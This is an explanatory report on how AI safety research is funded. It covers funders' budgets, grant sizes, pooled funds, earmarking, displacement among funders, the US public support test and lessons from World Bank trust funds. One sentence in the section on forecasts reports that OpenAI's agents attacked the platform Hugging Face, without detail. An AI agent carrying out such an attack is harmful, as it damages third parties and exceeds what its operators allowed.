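# Funding structures for AI safety research: pooled funds, multi-year commitments, earmarking and reporting

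## Who funds AI safety research, and what a grant agreement settles

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from advanced AI systems, especially catastrophic harm. Technical work includes interpretability, the study of how the computations inside a model produce its behaviour; evaluations, which measure what a model can do and how it acts when tested; and control, the design of safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against the people using it. Most funders use the same budget for research on AI governance and for "field-building", which means training new researchers and supporting their careers. AI companies pay for a good deal of safety research by their own staff. Outside the companies, grants fund much of the work. A grant is money that a funder gives for an agreed purpose without expecting repayment or a share in the results.

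Grants go to individuals, new organisations, established nonprofits and university groups, and the sums vary widely. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, gives people and young projects between $100 and $200,000, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders from the online funding platform Manifund. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly funds university researchers and in 2025 divided about $10 million among 27 projects. Redwood Research, an established nonprofit that works on AI control, is to get more than $70 million over two years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Resolution, a new laboratory for alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), opened with $160 million from a single funder, according to its *Announcing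 our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

### The funders in late 2026

The table gives Manifund's figures as of 1 November 2026. Many are best guesses from public information. Staff means full-time equivalents who work on AI safety funding.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 giving | Expected 2026 giving | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker for Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, among others | $409M | $1B | 75 |
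| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60M | $200M | 18 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools money from over a dozen donors | no figure | $100M | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Gives for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | 10 |
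| Lightcone Commons | New multi-donor fund with part-time evaluators | $0 | $45M | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15M | $40M | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation | $10M | $20M | 2 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation with small grants | $0 | $11M | 1 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10M | 2 |
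| Manifund | Platform for public proposals | $6M | $8M | 2 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 1 |

The thirteen rows add up to about $1.85 billion of expected giving in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $1 billion of that, or 54%. Together, Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview account for 78%.

The 54% is approximate, partly because funders also fund one another, so the rows overlap. For example, Coefficient Giving made BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and offered about $5 million for Lightcone Commons' first round. If Coefficient's billion includes none of that money, his and Tuna's share of the total is closer to 56%.

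Sources also differ on what the billion covers. Manifund describes it as money for all catastrophic risks, and a Coefficient Giving job advertisement gives around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity together. But Muehlhauser (2026), in a Coefficient recruiting post titled *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected about $1 billion for AI alone, all of it from Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. Coefficient's September statement gives a higher total, with over $1 billion for technical AI safety, security and field-building and more than $150 million on top for biosecurity. If $150 million of the billion is for biosecurity, the share drops to 50%. If the whole billion is for AI, 54% may be slightly low, so "about half" is safe in both cases.

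Another problem is that these are commitments, not payments. Coefficient's 2026 commitments include the Redwood money and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, so part of the billion will reach grantees in 2027 or later.

By Manifund's figures, Coefficient's share was even higher in 2025, at about 72%. The fall since then is weak evidence of diversification, because much of it comes from the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million, and the foundation had published no list of its AI grants by 1 November. Without that $250 million, Coefficient's share is 62%. Coefficient itself still relies mainly on its original donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, across all causes, in a year when Coefficient directed a little over $1 billion.

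Funding for AI safety research has clearly grown. The Survival and Flourishing Fund went from $33 million in 2023 to $64 million in 2026. Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

### Many small grantees

By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. Most were "rapid grants" averaging roughly $3,000. Resolution's one grant is worth more than seventeen times that total. Between these extremes, the average grant was about $41,000 on Manifund's own platform in 2025, $390,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $1.8 million at Coefficient.

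Competition for the small grants can be severe. When grantmaking.ai, a project under Manifund, offered $1 million in the summer of 2026, it received 581 applications and funded 33 projects, at about $30,000 each. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction, divided $132,000 among eight of more than 100 applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund, an older source of such grants, made between 100 and 200 a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and it closed in August 2026.

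Newcomers struggle mainly because funders that accept general applications provide little of the money. Manifund's bulletin marks six of its thirteen funders as accepting them: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together these six expect to give $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total. Newcomers can also apply to Coefficient, which runs open calls on set themes and whose capacity-building team takes general applications. But most of the larger funders' money goes to people a grantmaker already knows or has sought out.

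The number of grantmakers also limits how much gets funded. The staff column adds up to 140 people, or about $13 million per person. Muehlhauser wrote that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money usually sits in an account for another year. A commenter doubted this, replying that five well-known organisations could each use another $10 million and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund finds such cases with temporary evaluators. Muehlhauser answered that good organisations can still be short of money because they want funders other than Coefficient and such money is scarcer, the extra spending falls below Coefficient's bar, Coefficient funded them recently and cannot reassess everyone every few months, or they are waiting in its queue. The last two reasons concern staff time rather than the merit of the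 work.

### Forecasts of new money

Most forecasts of a larger budget depend on shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, started the discussion in May 2026 with an essay on a "third wave" of American philanthropy. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that she estimated the two companies' stock market listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* gives the equivalent in annual giving as at least $37 billion. The essay *Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* gives a range up to $100 billion and calls all of it speculative. Forbes expected about $300 billion over several years, a figure that Fortune (2026) repeated in a July article.

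These forecasts depend on two uncertain inputs, the value of the assets and the share that donors spend each year. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave figures for both in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation with the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich. He took roughly $400 billion of assets at current valuations and assumed that donors would spend 10% a year, which gives $40 billion. The value of the assets depends on the prices of two volatile companies. Reich pointed out that in earlier waves of wealth even committed donors gave away 1% to 1.5% a year, which would yield $4 to $6 billion from the same assets. Spending 5%, the minimum that American law requires of private foundations, would yield $20 billion.

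Reich particularly feared that wealth advisers would steer donors into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that bring an immediate tax deduction and set no deadline for giving the money away. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted roughly that figure but noted that some accounts can still pay out nothing for decades. Reich also saw that the forecast could be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a reason to spend before it does. In Smith's interview, Berger said "we have basically no idea" how much money will pass through Coefficient.

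These totals cover all philanthropy, and no set portion is reserved for AI safety. If 5% of the new money went to AI safety, the field would gain $2 billion a year on Berger's figures, more than the thirteen funders expect to give in 2026. On Reich's lower rate, it would gain $200 million. Muehlhauser gives the only forecast specific to the field. He says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, part of it as investments. He is well placed to know, since Coefficient advises many of these donors, but he was writing a job advertisement and the donors have not committed the money.

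Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so some of this can now be checked. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three channels. The company has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged stock worth perhaps $23 billion, and the company will add about $53 billion in matching shares. The news site TechCrunch estimated that these two channels were worth $156 billion at $95 a share. Four days later, at $87.64, they were worth $144 billion. A one-dollar move in the share price changes the total by about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as the whole field expects to receive in 2026.

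The third channel is the promise of Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth, and estimates of its value have moved even faster. In January, Fortune (2026) put each founder's wealth at about $3.7 billion, which makes the promise worth about $21 billion. An essay that won a prize in the spring, included in Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, put the figure at $37.8 billion. At the listing price, the promise was worth $112 billion. According to the company's own filing, the pledges are voluntary and revocable.

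None of the three channels is reserved for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular populations and help for workers whom AI displaces, and it describes safety research as work the company does itself. Many employees also cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. A fund that opens in early 2027 should therefore plan on the money listed in the table.

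The new money has a drawback, even if it comes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood, which OpenAI brought in to analyse its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face, and which had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. The example is weaker than she suggests, because most of Coefficient's money so far has come from Moskovitz's and Tuna's fortune, which began with Facebook. But her warning is fair for the next few years, since a fall in AI shares would cut the budgets of many safety groups at the same time.

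### Five things every grant settles

Whoever the funder is, the design of a grant determines who makes decisions, how long the funding lasts, what it is for, what paperwork it requires, and how it ends. In an invented example, four researchers study whether AI models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The group spends $40,000 a month, of which $35,000 goes to people and a small office and $5,000 to computing. It has $60,000 in the bank and applies for $200,000.

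Runway is how long a grantee can operate on the money it has. This group's runway is six weeks, but it would be six and a half months if the whole grant were in its account.

One or two people may decide on a grant. At Coefficient, a typical grant now needs the active approval of one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Suppose instead that the $200,000 comes from a pooled fund, which combines several donors' money and allocates it through one process. If three donors contributed $1 million, $600,000 and $400,000, they in effect pay $100,000, $60,000 and $40,000 of the grant, though none of them chose the group and one might have turned it down. The fund's manager or committee makes the choice or, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's "S-process", it results from several evaluators' estimates of what each grant is worth. The group submits one application instead of three and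 receives one decision.

How long a grant supports a group depends on both what the funder promises and when it pays. Two hundred thousand dollars covers five months of this group's costs, and a multi-year commitment of two full years would require $960,000. Funders also divide grants into instalments, called tranches, and may attach conditions to the later ones. Resolution's grant has a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on its need for computing power. A laboratory with $108 million in hand can keep operating while the rest is uncertain. The risk is greater if the four researchers receive $100,000 at the start and $100,000 once the funder has approved a progress report. With the first tranche, they can operate for four months. If they send the report at the end of the third month and the funder takes six weeks to approve it, the second payment arrives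 two weeks after they run out of money.

Most of the restrictions concern what the grant may be spent on. With general support, the group may spend it on any part of its charitable work. Earmarking means that the donor restricts money to a particular purpose, project, place or type of cost. Suppose the funder earmarks $80,000 of the $200,000 for computing. The group then has $180,000 for people and rent, counting its savings, which lasts a little over five months at $35,000 a month. When that money runs out, the group still has about $54,000 that it may spend only on computing, but it can't pay anyone to run the experiments. The earmark shortens the group's runway by more than a month, even though the grant is the same size.

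The paperwork consists of an application, a budget, a contract and one or more reports. If the group is not a registered charity, it also needs a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and administers the money on its behalf. If the paperwork takes 100 hours, that is two and a half weeks of one researcher's time, which costs this group about $5,000, or 2.5% of the grant. On a $20,000 grant, the same paperwork would take a quarter of the money.

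Last, the agreement should state how the grant ends: whether the group can apply for renewal, what happens to unspent money, in what circumstances the funder may stop paying, and how much notice it must give. For small groups, notice matters most. Researchers have three and a half months to find other money if the funder tells them in the third month that it will not renew, but only two weeks if it tells them at the end of the sixth.

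## Deciding whether to pool money or give separately

When donors give separately, each one finds grantees, assesses them and signs its own agreements. A pooled fund does that work once for all of them. A donor can do both, as Moskovitz does.

### What donors gain and give up

When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, it argued that a donor working alone mostly hears about organisations that already have a network and a communications team, and that these tend to need extra money least. It added that people who read thousands of applications can spot gaps in the field and warn grantees about common mistakes. One more grant also adds little overhead for a fund that has already set up its checks, payments and reporting, while a lone donor bears nearly the full overhead each time. Pooling also means that applicants fill in only one form.

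EA Funds was raising money when it wrote this, and it conceded that some well-connected donors may find better projects than a fund would. On its page *Transformative AI Fund*, Giving What We Can, which advises donors, also favours pooled funds run by specialist grantmakers for work on catastrophic risks. But this is a general judgment about a fast-moving field. Giving What We Can has not evaluated this fund and probably won't until early 2027. The records of older funds in health and climate are better evidence of whether pooling works.

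Small donors have few alternatives. Coefficient advises people who give at least $250,000 a year, and Longview seeks donors of $1 million a year for its advisory service and over $100,000 for its private funds. The Transformative AI Fund takes gifts of any size.

The most visible cost of pooling is the fee. Lightcone Commons adds 5% to its grants, 3% for itself and 2% for its evaluators, and charges less to funders who move large amounts. Donors also lose control, which matters most in policy work, where a group's funders affect who will listen to it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives this as the reason Coefficient usually advises other donors on their own grants instead of creating central pooled funds. Right-of-centre groups benefit from identifiably right-of-centre funders, and groups working on European policy benefit from European funders. A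 pool can keep a clear identity by being selective about donors. Astralis, for example, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

Pooling also means that one mistaken decision affects all the money. Suppose any one funder has a 60% chance of refusing a certain good project. If the project applies to six funders who judge independently, all six will refuse it less than 5% of the time. If the six have pooled their money, they will refuse it 60% of the time. The real difference is smaller, because grantmakers in a small field talk to each other and share many opinions. Giving separately also makes it more likely that a harmful project gets funded. If each of six independent funders has a 10% chance of backing it, there is a 47% chance that at least one will.

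Pooling money risks leaving applicants with no other funder to try after one refusal. In *A qualitative case for LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund called itself the most obvious and sometimes the only place to apply for funding for much technical safety work. When its grants fell to 20 in 2025, any applicants who still relied on it had no obvious alternative.

### When a pool is cheaper

If 100 grantees each apply to six funders, they write 600 applications. Suppose each application takes the applicant 20 hours and the funder 8, at $100 an hour. Each then costs $2,800, for a total of $1.68 million. If the funders instead pool their money, the grantees write 100 applications, which cost them $200,000, and suppose the pool charges 5% of what it distributes to pay for assessment. The pool is cheaper only if it distributes less than $29.6 million, or $296,000 per grantee, because at that point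 its fee reaches $1.48 million and the total costs are equal.

Pooling and giving separately cost the same when the total given is *nw*[*k*(*a* + *r*) − *a*] / *f*, where *n* is the number of applicants, *k* is the number of funders each applies to, *a* and *r* are the hours each application takes the applicant and the assessor, *w* is the cost of an hour, and *f* is the pooled fund's fee as a fraction of the total.

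The result depends most on *k*, because the example assumes that every applicant applies to every funder. The table changes only *k*.

| Funders each grantee applies to | Cost of separate giving | Pool is cheaper below | Average grant at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $1.68M | $29.6M | $296,000 |
| 3 | $0.84M | $12.8M | $128,000 |
| 2 | $0.56M | $7.2M | $72,000 |
| 1 | $0.28M | $1.6M | $16,000 |

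An AI safety project can apply to about six funders at most, since only six of the thirteen in Manifund's bulletin take general applications. Two or three is probably more typical. When a project applies to two funders, a pool saves money on grants the size of those on Manifund's platform, which averaged about $41,000 in 2025, but not on grants the size of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, which averaged $390,000.

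But the example also assumes that every applicant gets a grant. If five groups apply for each grant, the break-even total is five times as high, because both sides also spend time on applications that fail. With two applications per group and five groups per grant, the total is $36 million, not far from the original $29.6 million. Shorter forms lower the total. Manifund reports that BlueDot's applications for career and seed grants take about 45 minutes, which would reduce the original figure to about $10.4 million.

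Grantees get most of the total savings from pooling. Avoiding 500 applications is worth $1 million to them, while funders save only their own assessment time, worth $480,000. A 5% fee exceeds the funders' savings once the pool distributes more than $9.6 million. Between $9.6 million and $29.6 million, pooling still saves the field money overall, but the donors, who decide whether to pool, pay more than they would by working alone.

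A percentage fee also doesn't measure how much work the pool does. The fee on $29.6 million would pay for 148 hours on each application, while a separate funder spends 8. If the pool does that much more work, its donors are buying better assessment, and the cost comparison understates the pool's value. If it doesn't, large donors should ask for a lower rate. At 2%, the pool would be cheaper than giving separately for amounts up to $74 million.

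### Arrangements short of a pool

A shared application achieves most of the saving without a pool. If the 100 grantees each write one application and all six funders still assess it themselves, the cost is $680,000, which is $1 million less than with separate forms, and no donor gives up control. On these figures, a pool with a 5% fee is cheaper than a shared application only if it holds less than $9.6 million. However, a shared form has to satisfy the most demanding funder, so it may take more than 20 hours to complete, which is a lot for someone who wants $20,000.

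Funders already share some applications. Lightcone Commons imports them from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. In its call for AI governance proposals, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) said it might pass promising ones to other funders, according to a forum summary.

In co-funding, several funders pay for the same grant or call while each keeps its own money and its own veto. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org co-funded a call worth up to $10 million on the safety of interacting AI systems. Co-funders can also share assessments. If one funder spends 8 hours on each application and the other five each spend an hour reading the result, the cost in the example drops to $330,000. But all six then rely on one funder's judgment, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

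With matching, a funder promises to give in proportion to what others give. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize for AI laboratories that inspect one another's security. Jaan Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, plus another $5 million in matching funds at a rate of 1:2. Since the prize can reach $20 million, others would apparently have to give $10 million for him to contribute all of the second $5 million.

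A match only adds money if the matching funder would otherwise have given less, and a donor's gift only brings in matching money if the match would not have been paid without it. When Lightcone Commons launched, Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others gave $10 million. The others tentatively pledged roughly $14 million in total, including about $5 million from Moskovitz. Only his pledge was large enough that withdrawing it might have left the condition unmet, so the smaller donors' gifts released no extra money.

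A funder can also pay a fixed share of a grantee's budget. The four researchers from the earlier example need $480,000 a year. Suppose a funder offers half and the group raises only $100,000 elsewhere. If the offer is half of the planned budget, the funder pays $240,000 and the group has $340,000. If it is half of the total raised, including the funder's own money, the funder pays $100,000 and the group has $200,000, which lasts five months. A grant agreement should therefore specify whether the share is of the planned budget or of the total raised.

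### Waiting for someone else to pay

Pooling money avoids displacement, which funders call "funging", where one funder's grant leads another to give less to the same group. Suppose a group needs $200,000 and a large funder plans to pay all of it. A smaller donor then gives $50,000, and the large funder reduces its grant to $150,000. The group gets nothing extra, and the smaller donor has in effect paid for whatever the large funder does with the $50,000 it saved. That is fine if the smaller donor likes the large funder's other grants, but many donors give separately because they don't like those grants.

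Once funders expect displacement, each has a reason to wait. Say two funders each think this group's work is worth as much as $300,000 of their other grants. A funder that pays the whole $200,000 cost gains $100,000. If both offer, they split the cost and each gains $200,000. A funder that holds back while the other pays gains the full $300,000. If neither knows what the other will do, the stable outcome is for each to offer half the time. The group then goes unfunded one time in four, although both funders believe its work is worth more than it costs.

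Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed this problem in *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015). He was deciding how much Good Ventures should give to GiveWell's recommended charities, which also relied on thousands of individual donors. Good Ventures could have waited until February and filled whatever gaps the December donations left. That would have fully funded every charity at the lowest cost to Good Ventures, but individuals who understood the arrangement would have had no reason to give. Matching their donations would have encouraged them to give, but it would have let them determine how much Good Ventures gave and to whom.

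Karnofsky chose "splitting", in which a funder decides its fair share in advance and pays that amount whatever anyone else does. Good Ventures would pay for either all of the most valuable funding gaps ($24.9 million) or half of all the gaps suitable for individual donors, whichever was greater. Half was about $44.4 million, so that was the recommendation. Karnofsky did not base the 50% on a forecast of individual giving, because a share set that way would shrink whenever individuals were expected to give more.

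Carl Shulman, who did some consulting for GiveWell, pointed out a flaw in this on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, in *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016). A gap left open this year may still be there next year. Suppose an individual gives an extra $10. Next year's gap is then $10 smaller, so a funder that pays half of it gives $5 less. If the unfilled half keeps carrying over, the funder gives $2.50 less the year after, and so on, until its reductions add up to nearly the whole $10.

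Another critic, Hoffman, objected in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* to the guarded attitude behind splitting, in which a donor protects its own interests by giving no more than its fair share. In a related essay, *GiveWell*, he argued that a funder with better uses for its money than these charities should give them nothing. A funder without better uses should minimize its contribution only if it thinks other donors would otherwise spend their money on something worse. Good Ventures dropped the 50% rule in 2016 and set a budget that no longer depended on the size of the gaps.

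Splitting is less useful in AI safety than it was for GiveWell's charities. Karnofsky turned to it because nobody can negotiate with thousands of individual donors, and he noted that two major donors can often agree on a division. Thirteen funders can do the same, and the S-process has a formal rule for dividing costs between them. He also thought incentives for other donors matter less when a grantee has no other likely supporters, as is the case for many small groups and individuals. For them, half a grant may be useless. A bed net charity can buy next year the nets it couldn't afford this year, but a researcher who takes another job after a month without pay may not come back. A funder that likes a small project should usually pay for all of it, and negotiate with other funders only over large grantees.

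Waiting for other funders to fill gaps is also risky because their money may not arrive. In December 2024, 80,000 Hours' *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* mentioned the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, as a new source of larger grants. The fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but according to Manifund, that seems not to have materialised, and the figure no longer appears on the fund's website.

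### Depending on one funder

One funder supplies about half of the field's money, so many groups can't avoid relying on it. The funder itself, Coefficient (formerly Open Philanthropy), has argued against this reliance for years. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy had limited money, staff and knowledge and could not do some important work. In its 2025 article, Coefficient asked other donors to enter the field for four reasons: Good Ventures declines some good opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups; many grantees need a wider range of funders; other funders can correct Coefficient's mistakes; and the field is short of money.

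The point about mistakes has the best support, because Coefficient cited one of its own. It had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime. If the two had shared a pool and a committee, that work might have had to wait.

The shortage of money is now a weaker argument. Coefficient estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9 to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That is only five to eight times the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Coefficient also claimed that the grants it could recommend to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The claim is plausible for work that Good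 Ventures turns down for reasons other than merit, but Coefficient was recruiting donors and did not show the calculation.

Many of Coefficient's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so an outside gift can increase what Coefficient gives them instead of displacing it. If a grantee caps Good Ventures' share of its budget at *c*, each outside dollar lets it accept *c*/(1 − *c*) more dollars from Good Ventures. At a cap of 50% that is one dollar, roughly the "match" that Coefficient describes, and at 40% it is 67 cents. A donor should therefore ask a grantee whether it has such a cap and whether it has reached it. The gift may bring in more money if it has, but may bring in none if Coefficient was about to cover the whole gap.

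FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research and runs events and programmes for researchers, is an example of an organisation with several funders. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), reports more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 and names five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30. It said that having a range of funders helped it offer long-term jobs, stay independent and withstand changes in funding conditions.

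The announcement names five funders but gives no amounts, so it doesn't show that the money is spread out. Coefficient probably supplied most of the $30 million, since Schmidt Sciences spent about $10 million on AI safety in all of 2025, the AI Safety Fund began as an initiative of just over $10 million for the whole field, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's average grant was $390,000. Coefficient has also funded the Georgetown centre, so the five may not be fully independent. If Coefficient withdrew, FAR.AI might still have to shrink a great deal, though it would have four funders who already knew its work.

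Having five funders costs an organisation as large as FAR.AI very little. At 20 hours per application, FAR.AI would have spent $10,000 of staff time to raise $30 million. A group raising $100,000 in five equal grants would spend the same $10,000, which is a tenth of its money.

### The public support test

American charities have a legal reason to avoid relying on one donor. The Internal Revenue Service divides them into public charities, which draw on a range of sources, and private foundations, which usually have one or a few (Philanthropy Roundtable, *Decoding the Public Support Test*, 2023). A research group normally wants to be a public charity. To qualify on the basis of its donations, it must get at least a third of its support from the public, governments and other public charities over the current year and the previous four.

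Only part of a large private gift counts as public support. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), each private donor's gifts count only up to 2% of the charity's total support over the five-year test period, with a donor and close relatives treated as one person. In the IRS's example, a foundation gives $80,000 to a charity with $600,000 in total support, and only $12,000 of the gift counts.

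If the four researchers had run a charity for five years at $480,000 a year, their total support would be $2.4 million and the limit per donor would be $48,000. If one foundation paid for everything, their public support would be 2%. To pass on private money alone, they would need 17 large donors. A group that gets 60% of its money from Good Ventures and 10% from each of four other foundations has public support of only 10%, though it might think of itself as diversified.

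A charity with 10% or more public support can still qualify if it shows in other ways that it serves and draws on the public. The federal regulation *26 CFR § 1.170A–9* (2014) requires it to keep seeking public or government support, and counts a representative board in its favour. For research institutions, regularly publishing widely used studies also counts, which should help many AI safety groups. A charity may also exclude an "unusual grant" from the calculation if it is a large and unexpected gift from a disinterested donor, but a main funder's third renewal would be hard to describe that way.

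The public support test doesn't apply to new charities for their first five years, provided they could reasonably expect to pass it. After that, a charity that passes in one year also qualifies for the next. A charity that fails both versions of the test two years in a row generally becomes a private foundation, which files a different annual return and pays tax on its investment income. Groups under a fiscal sponsor are not tested, because the sponsor is the charity.

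Money from a pooled fund can solve the problem if the fund is itself a publicly supported charity, because its grants then count in full. If such a fund paid the four researchers $752,000 of their $2.4 million, one foundation could pay the rest and they would reach exactly a third. The 2% limit still applies to money that a donor gave to the pool on the understanding, stated or implied, that it would go to this group. It also applies if a committee only recommends grants and each donor's foundation pays the group directly.

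The public support test is a poor measure of how much a group depends on one decision. A group that gets all its money from one pooled charity scores 100%, but it can still lose everything if one committee turns it down. The pool has to pass the test too. A new charity with three large donors and no other income has public support of 6%, so it has five years to find more donors unless it operates inside a charity with broader support.

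## Checking a new fund against the record of older thematic funds

A thematic fund restricts its money to one subject, such as malaria, climate or AI safety, but not to one project. Governments have founded hundreds of them since the 1960s, and critics usually complain that there are too many. Anyone starting another AI safety fund would benefit from knowing how these funds became so numerous and which of the resulting problems a small research field would share.

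### Why thematic funds multiply

For *Trust Fund Support for Development* (2011), an evaluation of the World Bank's trust funds, the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group interviewed 55 officials from eight donors about their motives. A trust fund holds donors' money apart from the Bank's own, for purposes the donors and the Bank have agreed on. All eight donors used trust funds to fill gaps in the existing system, for example by giving grants to territories that cannot borrow from the Bank. Six wanted to direct money to particular issues or countries, which the Bank doesn't allow with ordinary contributions, and five wanted to influence the Bank itself. None had an overall strategy for using trust funds. They decided case by case, mostly for political reasons.

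It is less clear that donors gain visibility. The Bank's managers, citing an OECD report, said that they do. The evaluators found that donors typically get less credit from a trust fund, which is one reason they insist on special reports to show their parliaments. Both could be right if they were comparing trust funds with different things. A government probably gets less credit for a share of a joint fund than for its own project, but more than for money that goes into the Bank's general budget.

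Recipients bear much of the cost. In the pooling example from the previous section, each extra application form used $200,000 worth of applicants' time, which doesn't appear in a donor's accounts. Officials in recipient countries told the World Bank evaluators that trust funds required plans and reports they had already written for someone else, set eligibility rules that didn't suit their countries, and paid out unpredictably.

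No single donor has much reason to hold back. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses multilateral organisations, describes a similar problem with the UN's core budget. Every donor benefits from the UN's shared staff and systems whether or not it pays for them, so donors underfund them.

### World Bank trust funds

The Bank's first trust fund dates from 1960, when several donors helped finance the Indus Basin Project in Pakistan. By fiscal 2010, the Bank had about 1,075 active trust funds for some 205 donors. Donors paid in $57.5 billion between fiscal 2002 and 2010, and annual payments out of the funds grew fivefold, to $9.5 billion.

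More than half of the contributions went to 16 "financial intermediary funds", for which the Bank holds the money and a separate governing body decides how to spend it. The largest, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, received $15.8 billion. Most of the small funds were among those the Bank managed itself. In fiscal 2008–10, single-donor funds made up 65% of the Bank-managed funds but only 26% of the money those funds paid out. The average multi-donor fund therefore paid out about five times as much as the average single-donor fund.

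The evaluators drew a random sample of 36 trust-funded programmes and studied eight countries or territories in depth. Among multi-country programmes, 18 of the 20 with several donors had made substantial progress towards their objectives, compared with 7 of the 13 with a single donor. A gap this wide would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But some of the single-donor programmes counted as failures because they had no data or had never defined their intended results. The evaluation also did not measure effects on people's lives.

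The World Bank evaluators attributed the weaker programmes' performance to donor control. Donors to those programmes tended to keep a say over individual grants, as the Netherlands, Norway and Japan did in three funds that made limited progress. Donors to the African Catalytic Growth Fund left management to the Bank's Africa staff, and its projects did about as well as the Bank's ordinary projects in poor countries. When a fund worked in only one country, the number of donors made no difference to performance. The evidence therefore supports delegating decisions more strongly than it supports pooling itself.

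Trust funds also did less than their founders had hoped. The evaluators found no clear evidence that the funds increased total aid, because donors mostly moved money within fixed budgets. The Bank's managers replied that trust funds can attract money from outside official aid. Although 12 of the 36 programmes aimed to test or spread innovations, the evaluators identified few real ones. Programmes that made many small grants mostly failed to collect what they had learned about which grants worked.

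The evaluation recommended merging a set of multi-country funds into a small number of "umbrella" facilities, each with several donors, one way of allocating money and one shared annual report. The evaluators wanted two or more of these by July 2012 and full conversion by the end of 2016. Management rejected the wider scheme but accepted the umbrella idea in principle, while warning that donors had political reasons for wanting their own funds. Many donors apparently didn't know how fragmented the funding was. A Bank manager said donors were surprised by the Bank's analysis of the fragmentation, according to *Marginal, no more*, from the news site Devex, which put the total in June 2011 at 1,038 funds worth $29.1 billion.

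The merger took much longer than the evaluators had wanted. The World Bank still had 540 trust funds at the end of 2019, according to its *Trust Fund Reform* (2021), and 70% of them held only about 7% of the money. The average fund in the other 30% was therefore about 31 times as large. The Bank planned 71 umbrella programmes that would hold 90% of the value. It would allow a new standalone fund only if the fund's purpose fitted none of the umbrellas.

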